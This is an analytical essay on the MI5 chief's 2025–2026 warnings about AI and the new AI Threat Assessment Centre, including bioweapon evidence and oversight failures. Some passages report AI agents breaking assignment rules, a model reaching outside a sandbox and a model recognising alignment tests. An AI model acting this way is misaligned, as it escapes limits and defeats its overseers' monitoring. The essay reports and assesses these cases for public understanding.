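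It is fair to question how much MI5 knows about autonomous AI, since its skills are in following suspects and recruiting informants. Other organisations are better suited to most of the work on keeping such systems under control. AISI has one team that designs ways to stop AI systems undermining human control and another that funds research on aligning them with human intentions. The government had also commissioned the research organisation RAND to study how to prepare for loss-of-control incidents, and RAND reported in July 2025, three months before the speech. According to the House of Lords Library's summary, RAND advised governments and developers to agree on what counts as loss of control and how to detect it. It also advised developers to have procedures for raising the alarm and containing a system quickly.

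MI5 can contribute here. Its protective arm already advises the operators of critical infrastructure, where an AI system with too much access could do the most damage. Bengio and colleagues also note that somebody could design or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe AI should be free of it, and finding such a person is ordinary MI5 work. McCallum named GCHQ and AISI in the same sentence, so he was not claiming the subject for his own agency.

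### How the press told it

Reuters covered the speech in two reports. The main one, published by AL-Monitor as *UK facing growing threat from Russia, Iran, and terrorists, MI5 chief says* (2025), led with hostile states and terrorism. The other, by Holden (2025), covered the AI passage and mentioned the "Terminator" films, though its opening sentence made clear that McCallum was not predicting doom. Holden's summary of how terrorists use AI left out weapons research, arguably the most alarming item on McCallum's list.

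The Independent reported that British spies had "begun work on tackling" the potential risk from "rogue" AI systems. McCallum did not use the word "rogue" and had spoken of thinking and scoping, though he also said "We're on the case", which partly excuses the report's wording. The BBC gave AI one sentence in its report on the whole speech. A reader who saw only one of the stories about AI could easily have thought it was McCallum's main subject.

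### The House of Lords and the minister

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, secured the January debate by asking what the government was doing to keep advanced AI "safe and controllable" in view of McCallum's warning. ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence (AI that would outdo people at every mental task), helped him with his speech. The written question quoted McCallum in full, but in the speech Fairfax left out the words "potential future", so McCallum seemed to be warning simply of "risks".

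Fairfax wanted the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. McCallum had mentioned neither superintelligence nor extinction. His argument does not lead to Fairfax's demands either, because a ban is far more burdensome than a planning team and would need stronger evidence to justify it. But his office gave the cause authority, and Baroness Harding cited fears "expressed by the head of MI5 no less". Her own proposal was milder, an inquiry modelled on Mary Warnock's 1980s review of embryo research, which produced a 14-day limit that has lasted 40 years.

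Lord Leong, replying for the government, said the warning had been about "responsibility" rather than panic or science fiction, though McCallum had not used the word "responsibility" when discussing autonomous AI. Leong pointed out that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models, and that the government was putting up to £15 million into research on keeping AI controllable. He did not promise a bill, although Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. He said most AI should be regulated "at the point of use".

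Lord Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether that gave developers a free pass. Leong answered that AI has many levels and the government was still working out at which level to regulate it. The question bore directly on McCallum's warning, because rules for a bank or a hospital that uses AI do little about a system that evades control while its developer is still testing it. Peers returned to superintelligence on 26 January. According to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the government's position then was that people were still debating what superintelligence meant and whether anyone could achieve it.

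### False evidence and the question of trust

Straight after "We're on the case", McCallum turned to MI5's difficulties in the courts. In January 2022 a senior MI5 officer told the High Court that the agency had neither confirmed nor denied to a BBC journalist that a certain man was its informant. The government was trying to stop the BBC naming the man, whom the BBC accused of abusing two women. According to the Divisional Court's *HM Attorney General v BBC; R (Beth) v Investigatory Powers Tribunal* (2025), MI5's head of communications had in fact told the journalist in June 2020 that the man was an MI5 agent. The court found out only because the journalist came across his notes and recordings.

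In July 2025 the judges concluded that the false evidence had misled the High Court, a tribunal and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the watchdog for MI5's use of surveillance and informants. They also said that MI5's own investigations had serious flaws. A new, independent investigation had been under way for a month when McCallum gave his speech. He said that the courts had "justly criticised" MI5, and that a secret agency had an extra duty to be accurate in court.

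That investigation reported in July 2026. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) lists "serious and systemic failures", including that some in MI5 knew the truth while the false account persisted. MI5 had also given IPCO incorrect assurances. The Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, said that such failings "undermine the entire basis of oversight and accountability". Lawless (2026) reported in *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* that the Home Secretary promised to strengthen oversight and that McCallum said MI5 recognised the seriousness of its failings "without hesitation".

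The affair damages McCallum's assurances about MI5's own work more than his warning about autonomous AI. The public has to rely on watchdogs, such as the one MI5 misled, to check his claim that the agency uses AI "ethically and responsibly". "We're on the case" is just as hard to check. He cited no secret intelligence for his warning about autonomous AI, so anyone can weigh it against the published research.

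On 3 November 2026 the High Court decided against contempt proceedings, saying they would not be in the public interest. Prosecutors could still consider other offences if the police found enough evidence. McCallum apologised again, according to The Straits Times' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026). The legal commentator Green, in *Spies and judges*, called the decision "remarkable and depressing". The judges had argued that a fine would take money from the fight against terrorism, but Green replied that courts routinely fine water companies and charities that could also have put the money to better use.

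## The October 2026 speech and the AI Threat Assessment Centre

On 13 October 2026, in his annual threat update at Thames House, McCallum announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC) inside MI5. A year earlier he had said only that people would expect MI5 and its partners to be thinking about AI that might evade human control.

Hostile states were still a large part of the speech. McCallum called Russia "aggressor number one" and said that operations connected to Iran had led to more than 50 arrests in Britain, according to *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), a Reuters summary published by Al-Monitor. Constantin's *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (2026) reported that MI5's state-threat caseload had quadrupled in ten years and that the agency was putting more resources into such threats than it had during the Cold War. *UK in ‘new era of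 national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026), a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, presented AI mainly as something that could worsen all these dangers, though McCallum also called it a risk in itself.

### What attackers do with AI

McCallum said AI was "supercharging" the contest between cyber attackers and defenders. Attackers can use AI to search software for weaknesses, and defenders can use it to find and fix them first. Much depends on how quickly defenders can install the fix. A bank may manage it overnight, while a water company may rely on control equipment whose maker stopped issuing fixes years ago. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC judges that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known weaknesses in such old technology, at scale, across critical national infrastructure.

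He also said AI could produce propaganda tailored to the individual. A group that once wrote one leaflet for everybody can have software write one version for an unemployed teenager and another for a retired soldier. Neither of them may believe it, and McCallum was sceptical about an older kind of propaganda that week. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, had spoken on a podcast about Russian influence on the 2016 Brexit referendum. *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat* (Adler, 2026) quotes McCallum's reply that Russian trolls "didn't appear to do all that much at various points over the years". AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce and more personal, but his remark is a reason to ask for evidence that it works.

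McCallum's wording on terrorism had hardened since 2025, when he said would-be terrorists "already try" to use AI. In 2026 he said MI5 had "caught terrorists seeking to exploit AI" to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. This means MI5 has actual cases, but not that AI improved any of the plots. A man who asked a chatbot about the guards at a building and learned nothing useful would still fit the description. Khanna (2026), in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*, left out "seeking" and reported that terrorists were "already exploiting AI".

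McCallum said AI-enabled drones brought "a new twist". Police and soldiers often stop an ordinary drone by jamming the radio link to its pilot. A drone that can steer itself depends less on that link, so jamming is less likely to stop it.

### Bioweapons: the worst case, and the evidence for it

McCallum was most worried about a misuse of AI that had not yet happened. He feared that AI could "change the stakes" on bioweapons (CNA, *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*, 2026). He meant new weapons as well as existing ones, and Reuters understood him to be referring to terrorists in particular.

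The Guardian asked specialists how realistic this was. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London said that well-resourced groups and states were the more immediate concern. She said AI "amplifies expertise that is already there" rather than removing the need for it. Information is only part of what a weapon-maker needs, and she listed know-how, materials, equipment and delivery as barriers that remain high.

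The case of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo gives her argument some support. The sect had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks in the 1990s still failed. Her argument is only partly reassuring, though, because if AI mostly helps people who already have some training, it would help a group like Aum.

AISI tested AI models and found that they had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells, and designing one is routine in medical research.

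In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is better evidence than a model's exam score because the participants had to do the work by hand.

But the trial cannot rule out a modest effect. If 5 per cent of beginners would finish the tasks unaided and AI doubled that rate (both numbers are invented), then among 153 people split about equally into two groups, there would be about four successes without AI and eight with it. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size.

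The trial also provides little evidence about the models available when McCallum spoke, which were more than a year newer than those it used. Its participants were novices, so the result may not apply to the trained people who concern Lentzos.

The evidence here does not refute McCallum, who spoke of AI's potential. But it suggests that MI5 should worry more about a state laboratory or a microbiologist with a grievance than about a teenage extremist with a chatbot.

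### An actor "smarter than we are"

McCallum then turned to AI as a danger in its own right. He said humans have "no experience of facing an actor which is smarter than we are".

In 2025 he had talked about "autonomous AI systems" and said AI might never "mean" harm. "Actor" is a stronger word because security services use it for the people and states they work against. It places AI, at least grammatically, among MI5's opponents. He also shifted his emphasis from autonomy to intelligence. A supervisor can usually see what has gone wrong with an autonomous but stupid system, such as the coin-collecting agent that kept returning to an empty spot. A more intelligent system is harder to supervise because it may be able to predict what the supervisor is looking for.

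The alignment problem is most serious here, because a system that can work out which behaviour will pass a check may pass it without sharing its developers' aims. MI5 faces a similar problem with double agents, who also behave well while their handlers are watching. But the handlers are about as clever as the agents and can draw on a century of other cases.

The lack of precedent weakens the argument that people will cope with a smarter actor because they coped with earlier technologies, since none of those technologies could plan against them. It does not show that a smarter actor would be hostile, or that one is coming soon.

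### Systems that break their instructions

On the day of the speech, OpenAI gave evidence to a committee of MPs about "rogue" AI, meaning systems that act against their instructions. "I cannot assure the committee," its representative said, adding that more such incidents might come to light, Constantin reported. A developer has better access than anyone to records of what its systems have done, so if it cannot rule out further incidents, a government that relies on companies to report them will have an incomplete picture.

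In September, Oliver (2026) complained in *If AI could destroy us, why aren’t we screaming?* that journalists kept retelling the story of "swarms" of AI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents broke the rules of their assignment in order to complete it, and they need not have wanted to hurt the company. McCallum had described this kind of harm without malice in 2025.

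Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, tested whether its models would reach outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. Claude Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). However, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. The lower rate could therefore reflect better values, better awareness of tests or some of each.

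Together, the two results show that developers are finding it harder to tell whether a system is out-thinking them, though neither result shows a system doing so. McCallum's new centre will have to base its judgements on evidence of this kind.

### How the centre works

AITAC draws on experts from AISI, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency, which deals with serious and organised crime. McCallum, who had warned against hype in 2025, said the centre's job was to "separate the bluster from the realities".

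The centre produces what officials call all-source assessments, judgements that draw on every kind of information the government holds, secret or public. In a hypothetical case, an informant tells MI5 that an extremist group is using an AI model to plan an attack on a port's computers. MI5 knows who the members are and how serious they seem. AISI can test whether the model gives useful help with such an attack, and the NCSC can say whether the port's systems have the weakness the group hopes to exploit. The National Crime Agency may know that criminals are already selling a better tool. From this information, analysts might conclude that the group is unlikely to succeed within six months but could buy what it lacks. Investigators still decide whom to follow, and ministers decide on policy.

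No single contributor could have reached that conclusion. Working alone, MI5 might have overrated the plot because the plotters were determined, and AISI might have dismissed it because the model was unhelpful.

The AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC) is modelled on the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC), which the government set up in 2003. JTAC also sits in MI5, brings together staff from the police, the intelligence agencies and government departments, and sets the national terrorism threat level. MI5 later added a similar unit for state threats, so AITAC is its third such centre. The older centres study the intentions of people and governments. AITAC must also assess AI models, whose behaviour may change with the next version, so an assessment could be out of date within months.

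### "A single version of the truth"

When asked how the centre would work, McCallum said it would give the government "a single version of the truth", Constantin reported from Politico Europe. Without it, departments might give ministers competing views.

He has a point. AISI belongs to the department that also promotes the British technology industry, while the Home Office is responsible for public safety. If the two departments bring separate accounts of AI to a meeting, ministers may spend it arguing about facts, or pick the account that suits them. A shared assessment also makes it easier to tell afterwards who was wrong.

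An assessment that appears unanimous can hide disagreement among the people who know most about the subject. Before the Iraq war, specialists in Defence Intelligence objected that the government's 2002 dossier overstated the evidence on chemical weapons. Their superiors overrode them, relying on a secret report that the specialists were not allowed to see and that MI6 later withdrew. Lord Butler's official review concluded in 2004 that the senior specialist had been right to raise his concerns.

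JTAC has also been wrong without any such pressure. In May 2005 it lowered the threat level, and six weeks later suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee found that the decision had not been unreasonable given what JTAC knew. A new centre, however careful, could make the same kind of mistake about AI, where experts disagree on whether a severe loss of control is possible.

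A simple partial remedy would be for AITAC to state which agency disagrees and why, as American intelligence estimates sometimes do. A minister would still get one document, but without the impression that everybody agreed with it. A line such as "AISI considers this twice as likely as the other contributors do" would be more useful than an average that matches no contributor's view.

The centre is part of MI5, whose expertise is in finding culprits, so MI5's analysts may find it easier to study terrorists who use AI than to study accidents. How far the AISI staff offset this depends on their number and seniority. The centre's size and budget are not public. The government publishes one combined budget figure for MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, so the centre's cost may never be published separately.

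It is also unclear what AITAC will publish. JTAC announces the threat level but keeps its reports secret. AISI publishes many of its findings, which outside researchers can then dispute. If the most important judgements about AI move from AISI's public reports into AITAC's secret ones, ministers may be better informed at the expense of everyone else's knowledge.

### Two criticisms from outside

Farah Pandith, an expert on extremism, welcomed the new centre in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5's Warning on a 'New Era' of Security Threats*. She said any militant group with internet access can now produce highly personalised material. She cited a newsreader that supporters of the so-called Islamic State had generated with AI. He appeared in a helmet and combat fatigues in a video that circulated after the 2024 attack on a Russian concert venue.

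Pandith complained that McCallum said too little about the algorithms that choose what people see online. He mentioned "polarizing algorithms" and what they feed to teenagers in their bedrooms, and he described a 13-year-old under investigation by MI5. Pandith thought these brief references understated social media's role in drawing young people into violence. She also noted that he never used the word "hate" in the speech, although hate crimes in England and Wales rose by 7 per cent in the year to March 2026. Religious hate crimes against Muslims rose by 15 per cent and those against Jews by 10 per cent.

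Her stronger point is about algorithms. Recommendation software is also a form of AI, and it already reaches millions of teenagers, whereas an AI that can out-think humanity does not yet exist. McCallum could have said more about algorithms and hate crime, but he could do little about them, because MI5 does not regulate social media companies and most hate crime is a matter for the police.

Dominic Adler, who worked alongside MI5 on and off for 20 years, criticised the speech in UnHerd, writing that it "read like the script of a spy movie". He added that MI5's primary mission, besides defending the state, is to ensure its own survival when public money is scarce, and that a frightening new threat can help with that.

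Adler is right that MI5 has an interest in the subject, but it can still be correct, and much of the evidence about misbehaving AI comes from companies even though it makes them look worse. McCallum has also given his critics a way to test him, because a centre meant to separate bluster from reality should find that some threats are exaggerated. If AITAC sometimes tells ministers that an AI threat is smaller than they feared, Adler's suspicion will look weaker, though such a finding would probably be secret.

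### MI6's chief in Doha

Blaise Metreweli, the chief of MI6, discussed the subject at the Doha Forum on 5 December 2026. She said that technological change has "incredible positive potential" but is speeding up and enlarging every threat (Metreweli, 2026, official transcript, *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*). She was most concerned about war. States already struggle to interpret hostile acts short of open conflict, she argued, and adding "increasingly available and autonomous tools" could bring "unprecedented danger".

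She warned of "potentially catastrophic risks" from AI and of "broad, complex cyber disruption ahead", according to SecurityWeek's *British Spy Chief Warns of AI’s ‘Catastrophic Risks’ and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (2026). McCallum had made no requests of AI developers in his 2025 warning, but she asked them to open their laboratories and technologies to testing and to keep humans involved in all key decisions.

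The heads of MI5 and MI6 therefore agree that AI could do very serious harm, partly because it is becoming more autonomous. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources would be, because the agencies share intelligence and advise the same ministers. If AITAC succeeds in giving the whole government one assessment, future agreement between spy chiefs will be even weaker evidence for outsiders.
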